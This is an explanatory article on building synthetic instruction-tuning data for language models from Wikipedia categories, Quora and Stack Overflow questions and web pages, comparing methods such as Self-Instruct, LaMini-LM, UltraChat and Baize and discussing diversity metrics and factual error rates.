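# Building Synthetic Training Instructions from Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, Quora and Other Web Sources: Diversity, Factuality and Risks

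## What training instructions are, and where outside material can enter

Synthetic training instructions are request-and-response pairs that one language model writes and developers use to train another to do what users ask. Models that write these pairs unaided tend to repeat themselves and get facts wrong, so developers give them outside material, such as Wikipedia category names, questions from Quora or Stack Overflow, or whole web pages. This material can make the requests more varied and give the writing model a text to base its answers on, but it does not always do both. A model trained on accurate examples can still become less truthful.

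Developers first pretrain a language model. They run a huge amount of text through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word (or piece of a word) well. The resulting model can continue a passage but is bad at following instructions. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should.

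The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on example requests and responses. The model receives the request as a prompt and predicts the response piece by piece, and training adjusts its parameters to make the example response more likely. Wang and colleagues counted only errors in the response, so their model learned to answer requests rather than write them. They also varied the prompt layout, including or omitting labels such as "Task:", so that the model would not depend on one format.

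Instruction data consists of request-response pairs used to train a model. People can write these pairs, but that is expensive. Wang and colleagues also complain that human-written collections lean heavily towards standard language-processing exercises. It is cheaper to have a teacher model write the examples, which are then used to train a student model. A seed is any outside material put into the teacher's prompt to start an example.

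### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Self-Instruct set the pattern for much of what followed. Wang and colleagues and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example. In each round, a program drew six of these human-written instructions and two that the model had generated in earlier rounds, and put them into GPT-3's prompt so that the model would continue the list with new ones. In further calls, GPT-3 identified whether each new instruction was a classification task and wrote inputs and answers for it. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer label before a matching input, because otherwise it kept producing inputs that fitted the same label.

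A filter then removed near-duplicates. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores the overlap between two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, even if other words come in between. The filter therefore catches "Suggest a name for my dog" as a near-duplicate of "Suggest a name for my cat", but misses the paraphrase "What should I call my kitten?"

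The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions by hand and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. GPT-3, which had generated the data, still improved from 6.8 to 39.9 on a test of 119 unseen tasks after training on it. That is close to the 40.8 scored by an OpenAI model trained on private user data and human annotations. So a noisy set can teach a model to follow instructions, which is different from teaching it facts.

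In one follow-up experiment, on a separate set of 252 everyday requests, the gains from adding instructions almost flattened after about 16,000. That would fit a pool that had run short of new kinds of request, though Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. In another, a stronger model rewrote all the answers, and the student improved by 10%.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) made the method famous. It used the same 175 seed tasks with a simpler loop and a better teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Generating 52,000 pairs cost under $500, and fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them cost less than $100 more. In a small blind test judged by five of Alpaca's own authors, the fine-tuned model won 90 comparisons and the teacher won 89. Newer data has since done much better. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues,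 2025) fine-tuned the newer Llama-3-8B on Alpaca's pairs and reported an average of 10.59 over four instruction-following benchmarks, against 28.17 with its own web-based set. A much stronger model wrote the newer set's answers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the requests alone.

### Why one model repeats itself

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt gives the same probabilities every time. If a few requests account for most of the probability, running the prompt thousands of times will mostly produce those few and will probably miss a one-in-a-million request. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even, but if it is set too high, the text stops making sense.

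*GenQA* (Chen, Qadri and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest demonstration that language models repeat themselves. Gemini 1.0 Pro, told 1,000 times to state a random colour, named only 33 different colours. When GPT-3.5 was given an empty prompt two million times, only 15% of the results were unique. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports similar repetition on a test that calls for words as unrelated as possible. The models' ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of their output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families.

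Switching to a second teacher model adds only limited diversity. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's responses to a query exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82. The study did not measure generated instructions, but "write a new instruction" is itself an open-ended query, so there is little reason to expect them to vary more.

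Models probably contain at least some of the variety missing from their output, but it is hard to get out. *GenQA* draws out variety without outside material by prompting the model to list 100 colours and then print the one at a given position, chosen at random for each call. This gave 383 different colours in 1,000 runs, and nesting a second list inside the first gave 782. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), based on 1.1 million poems from 16 models, likewise concludes that models can produce diverse content but tend not to, and that they come close to human variety when the prompt is rare or unusual.

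Seeds add variety because a different topic, question or page in each prompt changes the probabilities of the model's outputs. Clever prompting does some of this too, but the lists it uses still come from the model, and Wang and colleagues expected self-generated data to work worst for uncommon requests.

### Four entry points

Wikipedia has an article on lichens, which are colonies of algae or cyanobacteria living among the filaments of a fungus. Material on lichens can enter a training example in four places.

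| Entry point | What comes from outside | What the teacher writes | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic label | The word "lichens" | A request ("Explain how a lichen differs from a moss") and its answer | The teacher's memory |
| Ready-made question | Somebody's question ("Do lichens harm the trees they grow on?") | The answer | The teacher's memory |
| Page behind the request | The text of the article | A request ("How do cyanobacteria help a lichen on poor soil?") and its answer | Memory if the page is gone by then, the page if it is still in the prompt |
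| Text of the answer | A passage of the article | The request that the passage would answer | The passage |

"Memory" here means whatever the teacher learned in its own training and can reproduce without being given a source. Examples from the first two rows are seeded only. *LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023) used Wikipedia categories as topics in this way, and the chat model Baize was trained on conversations that opened with questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. The labels can mislead, because a dataset with Wikipedia topics and answers from memory may contain no facts that were looked up in Wikipedia.

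Descriptions of datasets in the third row need the closest reading. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a web page, has a model invent a user with a reason to ask something, and then has it write that user's request. A page on testing thyroid samples became a question from a medical researcher who wants to design a diagnostic tool. The page makes the request specific, but that alone does not guarantee a correct answer, and Zhu and colleagues warn that they did not assess their data for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements given as fact. By contrast, one branch of Jiang and colleagues' web-reconstruction method includes the page in the request. The student gets the raw page with an instruction to rewrite it, and the teacher had the same page when it wrote the answer.

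A grounded answer is one that the teacher copied from a source text, rewrote from it, or wrote with it in view. Answers in the fourth row are always grounded. The best-known form of that row is instruction backtranslation. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) kept human-written web text as the answer and had a model write the request. Grounding comes in degrees, though. In the other branch of web reconstruction, the teacher first answers from memory and then revises with the page in view, so a claim from memory could survive.

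### Three meanings of factuality

Papers on synthetic data use "factual" for at least three properties. Correctness is whether the statements in a training example are true. Support is whether the source text backs those statements, even if the source is wrong. Truthfulness is whether the trained model gives true answers to questions outside its training examples, or declines to answer them.

A question about Tanzania's capital illustrates the difference between support, correctness and truthfulness. Suppose a teacher model is asked the question with a 1970 almanac in its prompt. The almanac supports "Dar es Salaam", but that answer is incorrect because Dodoma became the capital in 1974. If the teacher instead answers "Dodoma", which it learned in training, the answer is correct but the almanac doesn't support it. Now suppose the developers train a student model only on correct examples,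 including this one. If the student then names the wrong capital with full confidence for a country it has learned little about, it is untruthful even though every example it saw was correct.

Alpaca did wrongly answer that Tanzania's capital was Dar es Salaam. Taori and colleagues do not trace the error to any training pair, and it may well have come from LLaMA's pretraining. They add that hallucination seemed common in Alpaca even compared with text-davinci-003, the model whose answers it had learned from. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that Alpaca did worse than its teacher on the third property.

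Grounding directly affects whether a source supports the text. It makes the text more correct to the extent that the source is right. How it affects the student model's truthfulness has to be tested separately.

### How to measure diversity

Three measures come up again and again, and they can rank the same datasets differently.

**Moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR)** measures variety of vocabulary. The plain type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In an example from Covington Innovations, the site of one of MATTR's inventors, "A rose is a rose" has three different words out of five, a ratio of 0.6. Long texts score lower simply because they reuse more words. To reduce this effect, MATTR calculates the ratio within a fixed-size window that moves through the text one word at a time, then averages the results.

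With a window of three, the rose sentence gives "a rose is", "rose is a" and "is a rose". Each has three different words, so MATTR is 1.0 despite the repetition. Bestgen stresses in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* that the measure misses repeats further apart than the window, which is usually 50 words. The score also depends on word position. In a five-word text with one unique word and four copies of another, a window of three gives 0.44 if the unique word is at the edge and 0.67 if it is in the middle. The first flaw is more serious for instruction data, because a dataset can repeat a long request thousands of times with almost no effect on the score. Two requests with the same meaning but different words also count as variety.

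**One minus mean pairwise cosine similarity** measures spread of meaning. An embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, a vector, so that similar meanings get similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Take three requests with made-up two-number vectors:

- "What is a lichen?" (1, 0)
- "Do lichens add nitrogen to soil?" (0.8, 0.6)
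- "How do I add nitrogen to my garden?" (0, 1)

The similarities are 0.8 for the first and second, 0.6 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third. Their mean is 0.47, so the diversity is 0.53.

The weakness of this score is that duplicates barely lower it. If 10,000 requests consist of 100 unrelated ones, each copied 100 times, almost all pairs are still unrelated, so the score is 0.99, compared with 1.00 for 10,000 unrelated requests. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with real data. A set of 10,000 examples with only 100 unique ones scored 0.634, the same as a random selection from the whole pool, but the model trained on the duplicated set was far worse.

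**The Vendi score** treats diversity as an effective number of different items. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, put the similarities between all n items into an n-by-n table K, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself. They divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues λ, which show how the variation divides among independent directions and which sum to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

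Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all items are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar. The three requests above give eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a score of 1.89, so they are slightly less diverse than two unrelated requests. The 10,000 requests with 100 originals score 100, and the 10,000 unrelated ones score 10,000.

The Vendi score also reflects how tasks and topics are combined, which mean pairwise similarity does not. Suppose that sharing a topic and sharing a task each add one half to the similarity of two requests. Two copies of "summarise a text on lichens" plus two of "translate a text on ferns" have a mean pairwise similarity of one third and a Vendi score of 2. The four possible combinations of those tasks and topics have the same mean similarity but a Vendi score of 2.83.

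The differences the Vendi score misses depend partly on the similarity function, which the user chooses. If the embeddings don't capture a difference, the score won't reflect it. Sample size also matters, because the score can't exceed n, the number of items sampled. According to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), some variants respond more to rare items and others more to duplicates, so "Vendi score" alone can be ambiguous.

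To test whether these measures predict how good the student will be, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets of equal size and correlated diversity with benchmark results. The correlation was −0.27 for the plain type-token ratio, 0.76 for average cosine distance and 0.78 for a version of the Vendi score. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the student, the last two fell to 0.51 and 0.60. Their own measure, NovelSum, gives close neighbours more weight and adjusts for crowded subject areas. Its correlation was 0.97 with LLaMA and 0.90 with Qwen. They designed it after seeing where the other measures failed on the LLaMA datasets, so the Qwen figure is the fairer test.

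The benchmarks in that experiment used GPT-4 to grade general chat responses. None of the diversity measures checks quality or truth, so ten thousand unrelated falsehoods would get a nearly perfect Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng, who proposed that score, want it used alongside a quality measure.

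## Wikipedia categories as topics for new instructions

Wikipedia's editors file its articles under categories such as "Machine learning", and the category names make a free list of topics. Wu and colleagues used this list to build part of the training data for LaMini-LM, a family of small language models, most with under two billion parameters. They worried that their teacher model, gpt-3.5-turbo, would not write varied instructions without explicit guidance, so they gave it the category names as topics. It received no article text, so these examples are only seeded with Wikipedia topics.

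### From 2.2 million categories to 3,500 topics

Wu and colleagues started with 2.2 million Wikipedia categories and selected those that had titles of fewer than three words, more than 10 sub-categories and more than 50 pages. The filter kept "Machine learning", which has 35 sub-categories and 200 pages, but excluded "Rock music groups from Ohio" because its title has five words. About 3,500 categories remained.

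The filter is this strict because long titles tend to name niche subjects, and the teacher's answers about niche subjects tended to contain factual errors. Wu and colleagues therefore gave up most of Wikipedia's potential variety before generating any instructions.

Even so, the filter is a crude guide to what the teacher model has learned. It uses the size of a category and the length of its name, but a subject can fill many pages that few people read. "Conidae", a family of sea snails with hundreds of species, passes the filter and appears as a topic in the paper's sample prompt. "World War II" would be rejected because its name has three words.

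A program drew three random examples from the Self-Instruct seed tasks and three random topics from the list. The teacher model then had to write 20 new instructions similar to the examples and on those topics. In the sample prompt, the examples are requests for a way to stay motivated during a workout, the qualities of a good sports coach and a named person's social security number. The topics are design bureaus, Conidae and infantry. In a separate call, gpt-3.5-turbo then answered each instruction from memory, as concisely as possible.

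Wu and colleagues did not use topics when they generated instructions from examples in P3 and FLAN, two large collections of standard language-processing exercises. Those exercises usually need a passage of text, and gpt-3.5-turbo often failed to write a suitable one.

Topics probably help because each one appears in far fewer prompts than a seed task does. At 20 instructions per call, a set of 270,000 without topics takes about 13,500 calls. Each of the 175 seed tasks appears in about 230 prompts, and each time it pulls the teacher towards the same kind of request. A set of 280,000 with topics takes about 14,000 calls, and each of the 3,500 topics appears in about 12 prompts.

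### Far fewer repeats, slightly richer wording

The sets with and without topics used the same seed tasks, teacher and answering method, so the comparison is fair. The diversity scores below are MATTR with a 50-word window, multiplied by 100.

| | Without topics | With topics |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-response pairs | 270,000 | 280,000 |
| Unique instructions | 200,000 | 276,000 |
| Lexical diversity of instructions | 72.46 | 73.40 |
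| Lexical diversity of responses | 74.36 | 76.70 |

The share of unique instructions rose from 74% to almost 99%, a big gain for three extra phrases in a prompt. The gain in vocabulary was much smaller, partly because MATTR barely penalises repeated instructions. But the topic-guided instructions also scored well below the 77.00 of Alpaca, which had no topic list but used a different teacher, text-davinci-003. On MATTR, the topics closed only about a fifth of the gap between gpt-3.5-turbo's instructions and Alpaca's.

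It is harder to tell whether the topics also made the requests more varied in meaning, because unique instructions can still be paraphrases of one another. Wu and colleagues plotted sentence embeddings for several parts of their data, but not for the topic-guided part.

### Rarer subjects, more mistakes

The filter doesn't seem to have solved the accuracy problem. One co-author graded 20 examples from each part of the data, from A (high quality) to D (unacceptable), and Wu and colleagues report that gpt-3.5-turbo was even more prone to factual errors when given topics. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and only one person rated it. The grades also combine accuracy with other qualities, so they can't be converted into an error rate.

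The likely explanation is that the teacher, like other language models, learned the facts repeated often in its pretraining text much more reliably than those that appeared once or twice. The boiling point of water appears many thousands of times in that text, while the diet of a particular cone snail may appear on only a handful of pages. If asked what the snail eats, the teacher will still write a fluent sentence naming a plausible animal. A narrow topic adds variety by moving the request away from the subjects the teacher would have picked unaided, which tend to be the ones it knows best.

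*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) measured this effect in ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote biographies of 183 people, and human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. The score is the percentage of those facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, and its score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in pretraining text. These scores exclude the 14% of requests that it declined to answer.

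LaMini-LM's answers were probably not nearly as bad as 16%. Biographies contain many names and dates, while a poem about infantry contains few facts to get wrong. The instruction to be concise may also have helped. Min and colleagues found that accuracy dropped towards the end of a text, and the topic-guided answers averaged 62 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 155 words for ChatGPT's biographies.

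### Little sign that the student benefited

A student model should benefit from more varied training data, but errors in the data should hurt it. To measure how useful each part of the dataset was, Wu and colleagues drew 52,000 random pairs from each part and fine-tuned six models on each sample, three sizes of Google's T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-2. The scores are averages over 15 language-processing tests, including science questions, sentiment analysis and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

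| Student (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | Without topics | With topics | Effect of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (61M) | 44.4 | 45.0 | 44.7 | −0.3 |
| T5 (223M) | 48.9 | 44.7 | 46.2 | +1.5 |
| T5 (738M) | 52.9 | 47.3 | 47.9 | +0.6 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 47.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT-2 (774M) | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 53.0 | 53.6 | 52.8 | −0.8 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 48.4 | 48.5 | +0.1 |

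Topics helped three students and hurt three, and the averages are practically the same. With one score per model and no error bars, most of these differences could be noise.

The benchmarks are also a poor match for the data. On average, both sets left the students slightly worse than no fine-tuning at all, mainly because the two larger T5 models lost several points. Wu and colleagues concluded that Self-Instruct-style data matters more for how people rate a model's replies to everyday requests. They collected such ratings on 114 requests, but only for their finished models, so the ratings don't separate the effect of topic-guided data from that of the rest. The benchmarks can still detect a large enough difference between instruction sets. The six students averaged 52.1 when they were trained instead on gpt-3.5-turbo's answers to Alpaca's instructions.

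Another problem with the comparison is that drawing 52,000 pairs at random removes many repeats even without topics, and removing repeats was the clearest benefit of topics. Suppose every repeated instruction in the topic-free set occurred exactly twice. The full 270,000 would then be 26% repeats, but a random 52,000 would contain only about 2,600, or 5%. The sample would keep more repeats if a few instructions occurred thousands of times each. So the ablation mostly tests whether the topics themselves are useful, and could miss a benefit that only appears when a builder trains on the whole set.

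### Why the hallucination test can't settle it

Wu and colleagues also wrote 40 questions that a good model should reject, ten in each of four groups. One group asks about things that did not happen, such as who walked on the Moon in 1955, and another asks about the far future, such as China's GDP in 2090. The third group is nonsense, such as a question about the square root of a tomato, and the fourth asks for obscure facts, such as the average daily durian consumption in Jakarta. People counted the answers that failed to reject the question.

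Alpaca failed all 40. LaMini-LLaMA-7B, which starts from the same base model, failed 12, and gpt-3.5-turbo failed one. The experiment doesn't show whether the broader range of topics caused the improvement over Alpaca, because the training data differed in other ways that could also explain it. LaMini-LLaMA-7B trained on 2.58 million pairs, of which about 11% were topic-guided. This mixture was some 50 times larger than Alpaca's data, and its answers came from a different teacher with instructions to be brief. To isolate the effect of the topics, Wu and colleagues would have needed to train a second LLaMA student on the same mixture without the topic-guided pairs, or with topic-free pairs in their place.

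The base model also matters a lot. LaMini-LM student models trained on the same mixture failed between 12 and 40 questions, and the smallest GPT-2 model did no better than Alpaca.

Even with the right comparison, this would be the wrong test for the damage that topics might do. A student might learn false statements about real but little-known things, or learn to make such statements up, and rejecting a question about tomatoes is a different skill. A few of the questions also have proper answers. "How many legs does a fish have?" is in the nonsense group, although the correct answer is "none", and a well-informed model could give a reasonable estimate of the daily visitors to Yongsan Station in Seoul.

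### UltraChat starts from famous things

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose topics differently in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. Their dataset, UltraChat, contains about 1.5 million conversations, and roughly a third open with a question about the world. Some of these questions came from a list ChatGPT wrote of 30 broad topics, each with 30 to 50 subtopics. The others started from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, which is a database of people, places, objects and concepts.

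Ding and colleagues took the 10,000 Wikidata entities that occur most often in Wikipedia articles. For each entity, they generated five general questions, 10 more specific ones and 20 "extended" ones, which resemble the originals but cover different objects or topics. Two copies of ChatGPT then held the conversation, one as the user and the other as the assistant. The assistant answered from memory, as in LaMini-LM.

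Choosing entities by how often Wikipedia mentions them seems a better safeguard than counting words and sub-categories, because models generally learn a fact more easily when it appears often in text. The protection weakens as the questions become more specific, since even a famous entity such as World War II has obscure details, and the extended questions can move to other subjects entirely. UltraChat's conversations are also long, averaging 1,467 tokens, which gives the teacher model many chances to make mistakes.

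The results don't show how well the Wikidata questions worked, because Ding and colleagues did not train a model without them for comparison. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on all of UltraChat scored 0.54 on TruthfulQA. Vicuna, a model of the same size fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, got the same score. Alpaca scored 0.43, but the version tested had only 7 billion parameters. TruthfulQA also wouldn't catch many errors about rare subjects, because it is built around common misconceptions.

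### Longer lists, same kind of answers

More recent methods have longer topic lists, and some no longer use Wikipedia. In *Condor*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model expand broad themes such as marriage and entertainment into detailed tags, and added trending topics from Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. That gave over 8,400 tags. They combined the tags with seven task types and three difficulty levels, and used Qwen2.5-72B to write about 200,000 pairs.

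They then tried to improve the answers without any outside source by having the teacher list each answer's strengths and weaknesses, suggest improvements and rewrite it. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the rewritten answers instead of the originals raised its average on eight chat benchmarks from 54.1 to 60.0, while its average on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding fell from 70.5 to 70.0. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that chat ability and knowledge are largely independent, with knowledge coming mainly from the base model. The result also fits the limits of self-criticism, since rereading an answer can help a teacher model fix vagueness or poor organisation but often won't help it correct a date it learned wrongly.

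Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, built Romanian models from scratch and needed requests about things Romanians discuss. Rotaru extracted readable titles from the addresses of Romanian web pages, examined about 500,000 and kept about 100,000, nearly 30 times as many topics as LaMini-LM had. A typical title translates as "the right to annual leave".

Unlike LaMini-LM's length filter, Rotaru's favoured longer titles, because very short ones were mostly identifiers and fragments. A small model then checked whether each title named a recognisable subject. This is a sensible way to get usable topics from web addresses, but it also lets in the kind of specific subject that Wu and colleagues had tried to keep out.

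The teacher, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, expanded each topic into a few sentences and then into a short article of about 2,500 characters. It used these to write requests and responses, which make up most of a set of 178,502 entries. Some requests ask the student to answer from the article. The article can fully support such an answer and the answer can still be false, because the teacher wrote the article from memory. If the article contains a made-up rule about annual leave, the answer will repeat it.

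Rotaru calls the method "topic-grounded rather than fact-grounded" and says that nobody independently fact-checked the statements, which is a serious limitation for legal and public-administration use. Coverage was also uneven despite the long topic list. Personal advice on relationships accounts for 10,656 entries, while economics and finance have few entries in most types of task.

### Stronger teachers know more, but rare subjects are still harder

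None of these later projects measured the error rate of its training answers, so there is no direct way to tell whether the problem Wu and colleagues noticed has shrunk, though tests of the models give some indication.

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked three models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and checked the statements against Wikipedia. They divided the subjects by popularity into three groups, each with a third of the total page views. Just 81 of about 41,000 rivers make up the most popular group. GPT-5 was more accurate than the small Llama and Qwen models at every level of popularity, but its accuracy still depended on popularity. In Chinese, the small models were about twice as accurate on common subjects as on rare ones, while GPT-5's gap was much narrower.

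*Beyond Questions* (2026) found more encouraging results for the newer GPT-5.4. The paper sorted entities into three popularity groups by how many statements Wikidata holds about them. For the least popular group, the model produced a smaller share of the known facts than for the most popular (0.34 against 0.47), but a larger share of its claims was correct (0.69 against 0.62). This would fit a model that leaves out facts it hasn't learned instead of making something up.

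*LLMpedia* (2026), which had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, also found few false claims. In a random sample, for subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the claims were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% could not be verified. For subjects missing from Wikipedia, a check against the web found 57.6% true, 0.6% false and 41.8% unverifiable. These figures aren't comparable with ChatGPT's from 2023, because Min and colleagues counted every claim that Wikipedia did not back as unsupported. The unverifiable claims are the main concern for a builder, who has no easy way to check them before training.

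All three tests let the model choose which facts to mention, but training requests often require specific ones. A model describing a little-known cone snail can skip its diet, but a model asked what the snail eats must give the answer, guess or decline to answer. The encouraging results may therefore not apply to narrow instructions.

A stronger teacher probably lets a builder use more specific topics than Wu and colleagues could, with the same accuracy. How much more specific is unknown, because none of this work repeats their comparison using a current teacher. A builder can also tie each answer to a Wikipedia passage, as *It's All Training* (2026) does, instead of relying on the teacher's memory.

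## Quora and Stack Overflow questions as conversation openers

A topic list still leaves the teacher model to make up the questions. Quora, a general question-and-answer site, and Stack Overflow, a similar site for programmers, hold millions of questions that people have asked. In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) used some of these questions to open conversations in which ChatGPT wrote both sides. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the conversations to produce a family of chat models, also called Baize.

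### ChatGPT talks to itself

Xu and colleagues inserted each question, called the seed, into a template describing a human and an AI assistant chatting about that topic, and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) completed the transcript. In the template, the human asks related questions until there are none left, and the assistant tries not to ask any. Each call produced a whole conversation, which kept the method cheap. About 55,000 questions each from Quora and Stack Overflow yielded 111,500 conversations for roughly $100.

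One Quora seed was "How do you fix a Google Play Store account that isn't working?" Writing as the user, ChatGPT reworded this into a complaint about a broken account. Writing as the assistant, it recommended checking the internet connection, clearing the app's stored data and reinstalling the app. The user then asked how to clear the data, whether that would delete anything and what to do if it didn't help. The assistant's last answer was to reinstall the app, which it had already suggested.

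Little of this comes from Quora. Each conversation starts from a single seed question, and they average just under four exchanges, so ChatGPT wrote about three-quarters of the user's questions. In this example it even rewrote the opening one. Xu and colleagues list more varied user questions as future work.

Xu and colleagues took only the opening questions for Baize's conversations from Quora and Stack Overflow, not the answers. The Quora collection they used contains no answers, because Quora released it as pairs of questions for training software to spot duplicates. Stack Overflow has answers, many of them good, but Xu and colleagues left them out.

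### Longer answers in version 1.5

ChatGPT wrote shorter answers when it produced a whole transcript at once than when it replied to one message at a time. Replying one message at a time uses more tokens, because every call has to include the conversation so far. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues nevertheless had a second copy of ChatGPT write each answer separately, and they used these answers to replace the ones in the transcripts.

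| Source of seeds | Baize version | Conversations | Exchanges per conversation | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 1 | 54,456 | 3.9 | 35.9 |
| Quora | 1.5 | 55,770 | 3.0 | 149.6 |
| Stack Overflow | 1 | 57,046 | 3.6 | 36.0 |
| Stack Overflow | 1.5 | 112,343 | 3.9 | 78.2 |
| MedQuAD | Healthcare | 46,867 | 3.8 | 35.8 |

Answers to Quora questions became about four times as long, and answers to Stack Overflow questions about twice as long. A user who wants detail will probably prefer the longer answers, but, as in UltraChat, they have more chances for mistakes.

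Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the longer answers were more correct. They used GPT-4 to score their finished models' responses and found that it strongly favoured long ones, so a higher score for a model that writes longer answers is weak evidence that those answers are more correct. The 13-billion-parameter Baize v2 scored 48.3 on TruthfulQA, against 39.9 for LLaMA, but it had also had another round of training on its own best answers, as ranked by ChatGPT. Its score therefore can't be attributed to the seeds or to the longer answers.

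The medical version, Baize-Healthcare, used questions from Quora and from MedQuAD, which pairs medical questions with answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. Xu and colleagues took only the questions and had ChatGPT write new answers, citing a report that ChatGPT answered questions about cancer as well as the National Cancer Institute did. This replaced a health authority's answers with answers ChatGPT generated without consulting a source, in a field where mistakes can hurt people. A healthcare practitioner helped test the model and approved its replies in a conversation about a swollen knee, which is far too little to establish its accuracy. Xu and colleagues warn against using it on patients.

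### What a real question adds

People ask about things that a teacher model or a researcher might not think of. *FullStack Bench* (2024) sampled 500,000 Stack Overflow questions and had language models label each by field. It reports that existing coding benchmarks cover a much narrower range of fields than these questions do. In one benchmark, DS-1000, more than 95% of the problems concern data analysis or machine learning.

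Real questions are also messier. People describe a symptom without knowing the cause, leave out important details, or just paste in an error message. Builders can reuse the form of such a question without its subject, as the FineInstructions project does by turning users' questions into templates.

Some real questions also rest on a mistake. A beginner in Python might ask, "Why does sort() delete my list?" The method sorts the list in place and returns `None`, so `x = x.sort()` replaces the list in `x` with `None`. A useful answer has to correct the premise before it offers a fix. A teacher model that makes up its own questions will probably produce few like this, because its questions tend to agree with what it would state as fact. Even when a seed question contains a mistake, ChatGPT may remove it when rewriting the question or fail to correct it when answering.

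Questions taken from a site also carry over its mix of subjects, which reflects who uses the site and what they need help with. UQ, a test set of 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, has 395 questions about science and only 16 about culture and recreation, according to Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions*. UQ's creators selected the questions, so these aren't the network's exact proportions, but a builder who samples such sites shouldn't expect an even spread of subjects.

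Duplicates are another problem because many people ask the same question in different words. Baize's Quora seeds came from a collection built around duplicate questions, and Xu and colleagues don't describe removing them.

Programming questions also go out of date as software changes. A builder can favour recent questions, but there are fewer of them. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, counted 674,425 new Stack Overflow questions in the five months before ChatGPT's release and 578,115 in the five months after, a fall of 14%.

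### How often ChatGPT got Stack Overflow questions wrong

Xu and colleagues give no error rate for Baize's training answers. The best available guide is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), which checked answers from the same teacher, ChatGPT, to 517 questions from the same site, Stack Overflow. The sample was balanced by popularity, by type (conceptual, how-to or debugging), and by whether the question was posted before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

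The researchers gave each question's title, text and tags to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, in a fresh session. Two of them then labelled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence, and an answer with any error counted as incorrect. They compared each answer with the accepted one, which the asker had marked as solving the problem, and also consulted documentation and tutorials. The labelling took about 216 person-hours.

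By this strict standard, 52% of the answers were incorrect. The rate was 45% for the most-viewed questions and 58% for the least-viewed. It was 47% for questions from before ChatGPT's release and 58% for later ones. The pattern is the same for rare Wikipedia topics.

Conceptual errors were the most common, appearing in 54% of the incorrect answers, and mostly involved misunderstanding the question. One person had trouble with the file upload control on a web page. ChatGPT discussed file paths and other irrelevant causes, while the human answer was to add an id to the form field. False facts appeared in 36% of the incorrect answers and faulty code in 28%, and some answers contained several kinds of error. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, so a filter that only checks syntax would have missed almost all of them.

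People missed many of the errors too. Twelve programmers, all but one of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They could run the code and search the web but not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, and some blamed the confident, textbook-like explanations. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of those answers were incorrect. That figure is high partly because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions incorrectly. The study is small, but the participants had only 20 minutes for about five questions each, and a builder who pays people to skim training answers will probably do no better.

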